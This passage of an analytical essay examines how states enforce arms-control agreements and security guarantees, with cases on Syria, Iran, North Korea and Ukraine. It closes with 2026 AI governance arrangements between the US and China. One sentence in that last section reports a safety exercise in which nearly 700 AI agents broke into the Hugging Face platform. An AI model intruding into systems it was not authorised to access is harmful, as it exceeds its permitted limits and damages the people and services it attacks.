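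President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier. He prepared to attack, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and when he asked Congress for approval, its support looked doubtful. Russia then proposed that Syria give up the weapons. Syria joined the convention on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Other countries had removed the declared chemicals by June 2014 and later destroyed them.

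An uncertain threat had achieved a lot. President Bashar al-Assad could think an attack unlikely and still give in, as long as he believed it would hurt him more than losing the weapons. The threat faded once the crisis had passed. The Security Council had said it would impose measures if Syria failed to comply, but it would have to vote on them first, and Russia, Assad's ally, could veto them.

Attacks with chlorine began in 2014, and in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, held the Syrian government responsible for several attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and Russia ended the team's mandate that November.

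Other governments then acted without the Council. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, and a year later it bombed three sites with Britain and France after an attack on the town of Douma. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after 2018. The bombing may have helped, but by then Assad had also recaptured most of the areas where he had used the weapons.

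Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted in 2018 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. No member requested a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool. Inspectors can begin one at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

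The full extent of the deception began to emerge only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with equipment and documents. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Defence24 reports that the bombs were empty and that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration remain open. Some of those questions may involve substantial quantities of chemical agents.

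The new government's cooperation has not ended the dispute over evidence. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador told the Security Council in September that he still had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against Assad. Russia has a reason to doubt them whatever the evidence, since accepting them would mean admitting that its vetoes protected a government that used chemical weapons.

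### Iran before the snapback

In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear work. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found that Iran had broken its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reports violations to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself. The Council can order sanctions, which each country then has to apply.

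The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and accept more inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that, according to IAEA reports, Iran was still complying at the time. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

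The American withdrawal weakened deterrence in a way that Iklé's argument does not cover, by giving Iran reason to expect punishment even if it complied. Suppose a state gains 8 by cheating, which it keeps even if punished, and loses 30 if punished. If it expects a 30% chance of punishment when it cheats and none when it complies, cheating carries an expected loss of 9, which is enough to deter it. But if it expects a 10% chance of punishment even when it complies, cheating raises the risk by only 20 percentage points and the expected loss by only 6, which is less than the gain.

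By June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. By the IAEA's measure, this was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June, both without Security Council authorisation.

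### How the snapback worked

The 2015 deal's designers had tried to prevent Russia or China from shielding Iran. In Resolution 2231, the Security Council suspended its sanctions under a special rule, called snapback, for bringing them back:

1. A country taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance by another.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
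3. The resolution fails if it gets fewer than nine of the fifteen votes or if any permanent member vetoes it.
4. If no such resolution has passed after 30 days, the earlier sanctions apply again automatically.

In an ordinary vote on sanctions, a veto protects the accused state. Under the snapback rule, the accuser can veto continued relief.

The rule for restoring UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal left room for argument about who could start the process. The United States tried to start it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members did not accept the attempt as valid, most of them arguing that the United States was no longer a participant, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

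Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the procedure was due to expire. They offered to delay if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, accounted for its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed for lack of votes, without a veto. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

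### Sanctions that some members do not recognise

Russia and China rejected the procedure. They blamed the United States for leaving the deal first, and Russia accused the three European countries of violating it themselves. Russia and China argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the old sanctions ended with it. Britain and the United States reply that the sanctions had already returned by then and bind every UN member.

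The snapback rule reversed the effect of the veto on one decision, but to make the sanctions work, the Council also had to appoint a chair for its sanctions committee and experts to report evasion. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China rejected eight proposed experts and the committee had no chair more than eight months into 2026.

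On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council again. The United States pressed for the Council's Iran sanctions committee to resume work, but Russia and China opposed this too (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate, although eleven Council members supported it. The panel had never had any members (NDTV, *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*, 2026). The sanctions still matter to governments and banks that accept them, but Iran can trade with partners that do not.

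### What the attacks changed

The attacks of June 2025 did much more immediate damage than sanctions did. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

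On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a longer war. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that this war also damaged nuclear facilities. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran reached a preliminary agreement in June. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026).

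The agreement soon collapsed over control of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes Iran's attempts to control passage and an American blockade of Iranian ports. According to CBS News' *Live Updates*, President Donald Trump said in early December that he no longer thought an agreement was necessary and would keep the blockade for as long as he needed to.

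The IAEA's latest quarterly report to its board, in November, recorded inspections in Iran only at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of the enriched uranium for a year and a half. Iran has certainly suffered heavily, which seems to meet Iklé's condition that the response harm the violator. But the response also removed much of the verification that any new agreement would depend on. The attacks may have worked better than anyone can yet prove if the uranium lies under rubble, but if Iran hid it and now wants a bomb more than before, they may have delayed the danger while making it harder to detect.

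### North Korea and the Soviet biological programme

North Korea's violation led to negotiation rather than a military strike. In 1992 inspectors found that its declaration of plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, partly credited sanctions for the agreement. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

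The Security Council responded to North Korea's violations with sanctions, but a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the work of the UN experts who monitored them. The United States, South Korea, Japan and others then set up a monitoring team outside the UN. NDTV mentions a similar team as one option for Iran. Such a team can publish evidence, but it cannot make Russia or China act on it.

The treaty banning biological weapons came into force in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a large biological weapons programme for years afterwards. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found their explanation plausible.

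Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it in detail. The British and American governments protested privately and kept his evidence secret, largely because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, or endanger agreements on nuclear and conventional forces. They believed the evidence but expected to gain more from their other dealings with the Soviet Union, as Iklé had foreseen. Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but later stopped allowing visits meant to confirm that it had done so.

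### How many agreements have oversight?

The biological weapons treaty was not unusual in lacking inspections. At Uppsala University in Sweden, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms-control agreements dating from 1817 to 2021. They sorted them into four levels of oversight:

- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has access and can check what states report.
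- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves, but nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** parties can raise concerns, with no binding procedure for settling them.
- **None:** the agreement has no system of oversight.

Nearly 40% of the agreements, about fifty, had no verification, making this the largest group. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was one of two such agreements from the 2010s. It expired in February 2026 without a successor.

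Wan and colleagues produced these figures in a two-day research exercise in April 2026, so they are best treated as a first count. The survey also weights minor and major agreements equally. Some agreements without their own oversight can rely on another treaty's. For example, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which reduced American and Russian warheads, had no inspections of its own, but inspections under an older treaty continued until 2009.

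Even the strongest of the four levels concerns only information. Syria and Iran both had independent inspectors, but the scale does not measure whether anyone had promised to respond to what the inspectors found. In 1985, SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, described the same imbalance as a wide gap between technical capability and political will, and warned that political progress could reverse almost overnight.

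### Are violations mostly deliberate?

In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most violators do not choose to cheat, contrary to what the discussion above assumes. They reasoned that governments usually negotiate treaties that suit their interests, that they accept that promises bind them, and that they save effort by following existing rules instead of recalculating every decision, so states tend to comply unless something gets in the way.

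The Chayeses named three common obstacles to compliance: ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time it takes to change an economy or a society. Sanctions do little about any of these. They are also expensive to impose, and governments use them unevenly. The Chayeses preferred "management", in which members share information, settle disputes about the treaty's meaning, offer technical help and press a state to justify its conduct.

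A dispute over a Soviet radar partly fits the view that persuasion can end a violation without penalties. In 1983 American satellites revealed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Soviet officials claimed that this one was for tracking spacecraft. The United States stayed in the treaty and kept raising the matter. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government dismantled the radar. But the United States had also said that it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone, so the Soviet Union faced a penalty for keeping it.

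The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the Chayeses in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high, but thought this might be because most treaties require little of states. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger enforcement.

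Suppose a country wants 100 missiles. Breaking a treaty that limits it to 95 might be worth 1 unit to it, while breaking one that limits it to 50 might be worth 8. If the country expects cheating to bring an average punishment of 3 units, it will keep the first treaty and break the second. Governments that foresee this will sign only the first, and a researcher will then find perfect compliance and no need for severe penalties. Raising the average punishment to 9 would make the treaty with the limit of 50 possible.

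States may comply with a treaty because it is shallow, meaning that it requires little they would not have done anyway. This is a strong objection to using compliance rates as evidence that enforcement is unnecessary. But depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, and calling an agreement shallow just because states kept it is circular. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was not shallow. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspectors monitored the destruction, and each side could stop if the other did. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew.

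Compliance rates also count undetected violations as compliance, which weakens the evidence on both sides of the dispute. Suppose states secretly break 20 of 100 treaties with inspections and 20 of 100 without them. If investigators discover 80% of the violations in the first group and 10% in the second, compliance will appear to be 84% with inspections and 98% without. Until the defectors spoke, a researcher might easily have counted the Soviet Union as complying with the ban on biological weapons.

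The cases in this section do not show how common deliberate cheating is, because historians remember the worst violations. But they suggest that management fails against a government that has decided to cheat. Ambiguity does not explain Germany's hidden weapons or Assad's nerve gas. Iran is a harder case because it secretly broke its obligations before 2002 but kept the 2015 deal until after the United States had left it.

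An offer of help can reveal why a state is violating an agreement. A state that lacks the means to comply has reason to accept, while one that is hiding weapons has reason to keep inspectors out. Assad's government in Syria blocked inspectors' access for years. In November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a minister in the new Syrian government said it had given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened sites that inspectors had never been able to enter.

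## Which treaty terms make a response more likely?

Negotiators cannot know who will govern a guarantor when an attack comes, or how much that government will care about the beneficiary. But they can write terms that remove excuses for not responding, make it more damaging for the guarantor to break its promise, or put soldiers and weapons in place beforehand. The table matches eight such terms to the failures they address.

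| Term | Failure it addresses | Cost to the guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Precise trigger | Guarantors dispute whether the promise applies | Less freedom to treat an incident as minor |
| Named leader | Each guarantor waits for another | The leader cannot hide behind its partners |
| Several obligations | One guarantor's absence excuses the rest | It may have to act alone |
| Pre-agreed penalties | The response is late or too mild | Lost trade, even when it would rather negotiate |
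| Legislative ratification | A later government disowns the promise | Months of debate and possible defeat |
| Joint command and planning | Guarantors decide to act but are not ready | Shared secrets and less room to stay neutral |
| Stationed forces | Help arrives after the attacker has won | Money, and soldiers at risk from the first day |
| Arming the beneficiary | Guarantors decide not to fight | Money, weapons and some control over events |

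### Settling the decision in advance

If a treaty's trigger is precise, the guarantor's officials know when they must act, but a violator also knows how far it can go without setting off the guarantee. In 2023 the United States and the Philippines agreed that their defence treaty covers armed attacks on coastguard vessels anywhere in the South China Sea. Chinese crews have continued to ram Philippine boats and fire water cannon at them, which causes damage but is hard to call an armed attack. A wider trigger would help only if the guarantor also promised a response it would be willing to carry out over a damaged boat.

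A treaty works better if it both names a leader and obliges each guarantor individually. Naming a leader stops guarantors from waiting for one another, and the individual obligations keep the others bound if the leader drops out. However, the leader bears most of the burden.

Pre-agreed penalties work best if governments have to vote to stop them, as under the snapback rule for Iran. The European Union, for example, needs the agreement of all 27 members to impose sanctions, so if it repealed its sanctions on Russia after a ceasefire, a single member could block their return. Suspending the sanctions instead, with automatic restoration after a new attack, would prevent this. But companies would hesitate to invest in Russia while sanctions might return overnight, so Russia would gain less by complying.

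A ratified promise is harder to disown, but it isn't permanent. President Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan by giving a year's notice, without asking the Senate. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without its consent, but the law cannot make a president send troops.

### Preparing the response

Joint planning shortens the time between a decision and a response, and it can give ministers smaller options than the vast mobilisation that French generals offered in 1936. It also commits a guarantor to one side, which is why Britain avoided it under Locarno.

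Arming the beneficiary differs from the other terms because the beneficiary can use its weapons without waiting for anyone else to decide. In the earlier four-step example, guarantors had a 30% chance of punishing a violator effectively. Suppose the beneficiary has an independent 50% chance of defeating an attack alone. The chance that either the guarantors or the beneficiary succeeds, or both do, is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. Without arming the beneficiary, making the guarantors certain to act would have raised the chance from 30% to only 50%.

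However, the weapons have to arrive in time. A rival that sees a large delivery coming may attack before it is complete. Benson and Smith found the same danger in new alliances.

### Abandonment, entrapment and emboldenment

Guarantors often refuse strong terms because they fear being drawn into a war. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two risks that a state faces in an alliance: abandonment, in which its ally fails to help it, and entrapment, in which its ally drags it into a war over interests it does not share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A beneficiary that fears abandonment wants firm wording and foreign troops, while a guarantor that fears entrapment wants to keep its discretion.

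A firm guarantee may also embolden the beneficiary to take risks it would otherwise avoid. In July 1914 Germany assured Austria-Hungary of its support against Serbia, and Austria-Hungary went to war three weeks later. But such cases seem to be uncommon. Johnson and Leeds found that states in defence pacts were no more likely than others to attack. Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) examined American military disputes from 1948 to 2010 and found only five in which an alliance had arguably drawn the United States in. Beckley attributed this partly to loopholes in American treaties, so the finding may not hold for guarantees without such loopholes.

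A firmer guarantee can make war less likely and still increase the guarantor's own risk of fighting. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance each year of attacking the beneficiary, and the beneficiary has a 1% chance of starting a war itself. Under a vague guarantee, the guarantor joins 30% of these wars, so it has a 3.3% chance of fighting each year. A firm guarantee cuts the risk of attack to 4%, but the beneficiary becomes bolder and its chance of starting a war rises to 3%. If the guarantor joins 90% of these wars, its risk of fighting almost doubles to 6.3%, even though the total risk of war falls from 11% to 7%.

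If the guarantor excludes wars that the beneficiary starts, and the beneficiary's chance of starting one returns to 1%, the total risk falls to 5% and the guarantor's risk falls to 3.6%. Governments have made bargains like this. When Taiwan signed its defence treaty with the United States in 1954, it agreed in an exchange of letters not to use force without American consent, except in emergency self-defence. Before West Germany joined NATO in 1955, it promised never to reunify the country by force.

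Excluding conflicts that the protected state provokes creates a new argument about who started the fighting. In a twenty-point draft that Zelenskyy made public in December 2025, the American guarantee would lapse if Ukraine fired on Russian territory without provocation. Russia would then have a reason to stage an incident, as Japanese officers did in Manchuria. A guarantee with such an exclusion should stay in force until an independent body establishes what happened.

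### Do tripwire forces deter?

Stationed forces are the most disputed of the eight terms, partly because governments hope that a battalion will deter as well as an army. Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for small garrisons in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have defeated the Soviet forces around the city, but Schelling thought that the United States could not have stayed out if its soldiers there had been killed.

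Dan Reiter and Paul Poast rejected this reasoning in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), arguing from theory and historical cases. They argued that a small force cannot stop an attacker from quickly seizing what it wants, and that the deaths of its soldiers may not bring the guarantor into the war. In their view, a deployment deters reliably only if it is large enough to change the local balance of forces.

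Korea illustrates their point about size. The United States withdrew its last combat troops in June 1949 and left about 500 advisers. North Korea invaded a year later. After the war, tens of thousands of American troops stayed, and North Korea has not invaded again. But South Korea also gained a defence treaty and a much stronger army, so the troops may not be the only reason.

Statistical work gives some support to the same view. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (2020), a RAND study led by Bryan Frederick, found the clearest deterrent effect for heavy ground forces, such as armoured units. The evidence that light forces deter was weaker, and they were sometimes associated with more low-level disputes. Governments tend to send troops where they expect trouble, which may make deployments look less effective than they are.

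Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested Schelling's assumption about public anger in *The Tripwire Effect* (2023). They presented Americans with hypothetical attacks on another country and varied whether American soldiers stationed there died. The deaths did little to raise support for retaliation. Real deaths could have a larger effect, because weeks of news coverage and a president's demands for revenge might follow. An attacker also can't be sure how the public would react, and that uncertainty may deter it.

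Under the earlier model, both sides of the dispute could be partly right. A guarantor with *S* = 12, *R* = 3 and *K* = 16 stays out. If the deaths of its soldiers raise *R* to 8, it loses 20 by staying out, so it acts. But if the attacker has meanwhile taken and fortified the territory, *K* may have risen to 25, and the guarantor still stays out. A small force is therefore more useful against an attacker that wants to take a few villages than against one that can overrun the country in a week. The attacker might have to fire on the guarantor's troops to take even one village, and then it could not present the seizure as a minor incident.

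### What governments have offered Ukraine

The negotiations over Ukraine involve almost all of these choices. On 6 January 2026 the Coalition of the Willing, about 35 countries led by France and Britain, met Ukrainian and American representatives in Paris. The coalition's *Paris Declaration* (2026) offered politically and legally binding guarantees that would begin once a ceasefire took effect. According to Fakti.bg's *The full text of the declaration signed by the coalition*, the guarantees had five components: ceasefire monitoring proposed by the United States, support for Ukraine's armed forces, a multinational force, commitments to help after a new attack, and long-term defence cooperation.

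France and Britain also signed a declaration of intent to deploy troops after a ceasefire, according to Reuters' *US backs security guarantees for Ukraine at summit of Kyiv's allies* (2026). The American part was less definite. Stezhensky's *U.S. support clause vanishes from final Paris Declaration on Ukraine security* (2026) reported that the final text no longer contained a line promising American support after another Russian invasion.

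The United States offered Ukraine "Article 5-like" guarantees in December 2025, but the talks stalled. Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and envoy, revived the idea in Berlin on 19 November 2026. He set out conditions in a post that Antena 3's *Jared Kushner anunță că Trump e dispus să ofere Ucrainei garanții* quotes in English. Trump would have to approve the guarantee, subject to "constitutional and congressional processes", and it would have to serve American interests. He would agree only if wider security arrangements made it "highly unlikely" that Ukraine would ever invoke the guarantee.

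If the United States will sign a guarantee only after other arrangements have made an attack unlikely, Ukraine can get one only when it needs it least. It is still reasonable for a guarantor to want to be called on rarely.

American negotiators have privately ruled out sending troops or setting up bases in Ukraine, according to Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). An American official said the package might include "support or other measures". But Zelenskyy has said that to him Article 5 means American and European forces and bases (UNN's *Zelenskyy questioned whether Ukraine and its partners share a common understanding*). He also wants a written promise that lasts for decades, well beyond Trump's term (Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Ukraine has yet to see written commitments*).

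Russia's position is unclear. Antena 3's *Putin a acceptat, în privat, ca Ucraina să primească garanții de securitate* relays a Washington Post report, based on one American source, that Putin had privately accepted a guarantee without Western troops in Ukraine. Under this arrangement, Russia would move its troops back from the border and receive sanctions relief. If it attacked again, NATO would quickly send forces into Ukraine and all the sanctions would return. But Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov publicly rejected any "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine.

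On 2 December Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said that the United States would take part in the guarantees, but he did not say what it would have to do.

### From detection to response in Ukraine

None of the four main proposals covers every step between an attack and an effective response.

| Proposal | Detection | Judging a breach | Decision to act | Strength of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
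| US-led monitoring | Good, if monitors can move freely | A commission would assign blame | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Multinational force | Helps near its positions | Little effect | Helps if Russia attacks its soldiers | Mainly through air and sea patrols and training |
| European commitment | No direct effect | Not yet clear | A legal duty, subject to national procedures | Unspecified "measures" |
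| American promise | Access to American intelligence | Not stated | Depends on the president and Congress | Could be decisive, but without troops or bases in Ukraine |

Monitors matter more for shelling, drone flights and small advances, which each side can blame on the other, than for a full invasion, which would be obvious without them. From 2014, a civilian mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe recorded ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine, more than 400,000 of them in 2017 alone. It had no power to act on what it saw and did not assign responsibility, and it had to close in 2022 when Russia blocked its renewal.

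Under the Paris plan, a special commission would determine who was responsible for a breach and decide on remedies. This would be an improvement, as long as Russia could not block the commission's findings or budget.

The planned multinational force would patrol Ukraine's skies, seas and land and help rebuild its army, according to the *Joint Statement* (2026) that the German government (Bundesregierung) published after the Berlin meeting. Its members held a joint exercise that month, mainly in Poland, with 2,800 troops according to EuroZprávy.cz's *USA chtějí pro Ukrajinu odlehčenou verzi NATO. Evropa poukazuje na zásadní problém*. This preparation makes a deployment more believable, but Russia has several hundred thousand soldiers in the war. In January, President Emmanuel Macron spoke of sending several thousand French troops, who would stay away from the front line.

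A force in western Ukraine would be a poor tripwire for an attack in the east, because Russia could advance a long way without encountering it. Soviet troops could not have taken West Berlin without encountering the Western garrison. Moving Western soldiers closer to the front in Ukraine would strengthen the deterrent but put them in more danger. Știrile ProTV's *Ucraina ar putea primi garanții de securitate de tip „Articolul 5”* reports that Russian officials have already called foreign troops in Ukraine a "legitimate target".

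The legal commitment to act after an attack is potentially the strongest European offer, but the leaders in Berlin said only that the guarantees "could include" it. It would oblige governments to take measures to restore peace, subject to national procedures. In Germany, for example, parliament normally has to approve a military deployment. Legislatures could reduce delays by approving particular responses in advance, such as air patrols or deliveries from named stocks.

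The plan also divides leadership between the United States and the Europeans, so each might wait for the other to act if Russia invaded again. The United States would lead the monitoring but does not want to station troops, while the Europeans would lead the force and rely on American support.

### Would a binding promise help?

The best argument for a binding American promise is that Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine but no member of NATO. Morrow's finding that alliances deter best between states with a history of conflict also supports a guarantee for Ukraine. Ukraine will have to defend itself somehow, and Zelenskyy estimates that without NATO membership it would need an army of about a million.

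Samuel Charap and Jennifer Kavanagh argue in RAND's *In Ukraine, Is the U.S. Promising Too Much?* (2025) that Russia would not believe a US promise to defend Ukraine. Three presidents have declined to send American troops to defend the country, which suggests that they did not think the stakes were worth a war with a nuclear power. Kavanagh repeated the argument after Kushner's announcement, in *US security guarantees for Ukraine are a dangerous illusion* (2026).

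Charap and Kavanagh also point out that the United States fought for South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1991 without a treaty. They conclude that American interests, not the lack of a treaty, have kept US troops out of Ukraine. But the same cases can also support the argument for a guarantee. North Korea and Iraq each attacked a state that the United States had not promised to defend, and then had to fight the United States. A clear promise might have prevented both wars. It would have been easier to believe than a promise to Ukraine, though, because neither attacker had nuclear weapons.

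In the earlier model, a doubtful promise can still deter if the punishment would be severe enough. Russia could be deterred if it thought there was a 20% chance that the United States would fight. But if it thought the chance was only 5%, a 90% chance of sanctions and arms deliveries might deter it better, even though they would hurt less than a war.

Charap and Kavanagh's most serious objection is that the United States might have to honor its guarantee, which would mean war with Russia and possible nuclear escalation over a country that matters more to Moscow than to Washington. Supporters reply that the danger of nuclear war would deter Russia too. Neither side can test its view safely, but a government should not give such a guarantee if it is unwilling to run this risk.

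The two analysts also warn that breaking a promise to Ukraine would damage other American guarantees. Six NATO diplomats expressed a similar fear about a vague promise, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO allies conflicted over U.S. proposal on Ukraine security guarantees* (2026), relaying a Politico report. Press's research suggests that rivals pay more attention to power and interests than to past broken promises, so the damage may be smaller than the diplomats expect. But calling the promise "Article 5-like" would increase the damage, because a weak response in Ukraine would lead others to ask whether Article 5 itself is just as weak.

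Some allies favor admitting Ukraine to NATO. Others want any substitute to include what makes Article 5 believable. Alyona Getmanchuk, Ukraine's ambassador to NATO, listed a binding treaty, an integrated command, joint plans, equipment and forces in Ukraine, and regular exercises. Ben Hodges, a former commander of US Army forces in Europe, called a NATO-style promise with restrictions on troops and weapons an empty offer.

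In *Envisioning a Long-Term Security Arrangement for Ukraine* (2023), Eric Ciaramella, a former American intelligence official at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed basing Ukraine's security on its own armed forces, with long-term commitments of weapons and training from its partners, rather than seeking a binding promise to fight. Charap and Kavanagh also prefer narrower promises, close to what the United States and its allies have already done.

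This has the great advantage that weapons already in Ukraine would not depend on a decision taken during an invasion. But keeping an army supplied takes new decisions every year. Congress held up a large aid package for about six months before passing it in April 2024. NATO members have pledged 70 billion euros in military aid for 2026 and at least as much for 2027, and the European Union is lending Ukraine 90 billion euros by the end of 2027. Ukraine would need similar help for much longer.

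Arms and suspended sanctions are the safest foundation because they depend least on what guarantors decide after an attack. An American promise could add to them if it named the measures the United States would definitely take and left open whether it would fight. A broad promise with no troops, plans or agreed response would add little protection, and Ukraine might have to give up a lot to get it. Grégoire Roos of Chatham House, a London research institute, warned that such a promise could be a "Trojan horse" if it came in exchange for Donbas and limits on NATO forces in eastern Europe (UA.News' *The Trump administration's proposal for NATO-style security guarantees for Ukraine* (2026)).

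The order of events could matter as much as the wording. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, thinks it may be impossible to get Congress and Russia to accept the same guarantee, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Process of approving security guarantees for Ukraine could delay the end*. Russia wants Ukraine to leave the rest of Donbas before a ceasefire. The institute warns in Fakti.bg's *Kyiv Risks Being Left Without U.S. Guarantees* that Ukrainian troops would then abandon their fortified defences there before any guarantee existed. France took a similar risk in 1919, when it gave up its claim to the Rhineland.

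## Would states enforce an AI agreement?

Ukraine's partners have at least drafted guarantees, but governments have not yet done so for artificial intelligence (AI). Two arrangements from 2026, an accord between the White House and six American companies and a dialogue between the United States and China, contain no promise to act against anyone who breaks them. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, under which states would limit the most dangerous AI development and could punish those that exceeded the limits, but no government has adopted one.

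### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its most advanced models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it creates no legal duty or penalty and assigns no agency to supervise it. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common auditor or testing method. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations",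 but until that happens the accord is an assurance by companies about their own conduct.

The American and Chinese governments announced their dialogue in the same week, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ on whether the subject is "Super Intelligence" or "AI". The governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, and to have a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

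The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one warns the other. A likely case is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Even when the channel works, it will help mainly with detection, and only if the country where the incident began chooses to use it.

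The dialogue is progress compared with 2024, when American officials went to Switzerland to discuss the danger of runaway AI. Their Chinese counterparts treated it as an academic question and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

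Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The reported agreement is weaker in form than even the Budapest Memorandum, which was a signed text with a duty to consult.

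Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a broader safety "pact" at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. But few people know what form it would take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a Politico report, and both the United States and China would have to approve it. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

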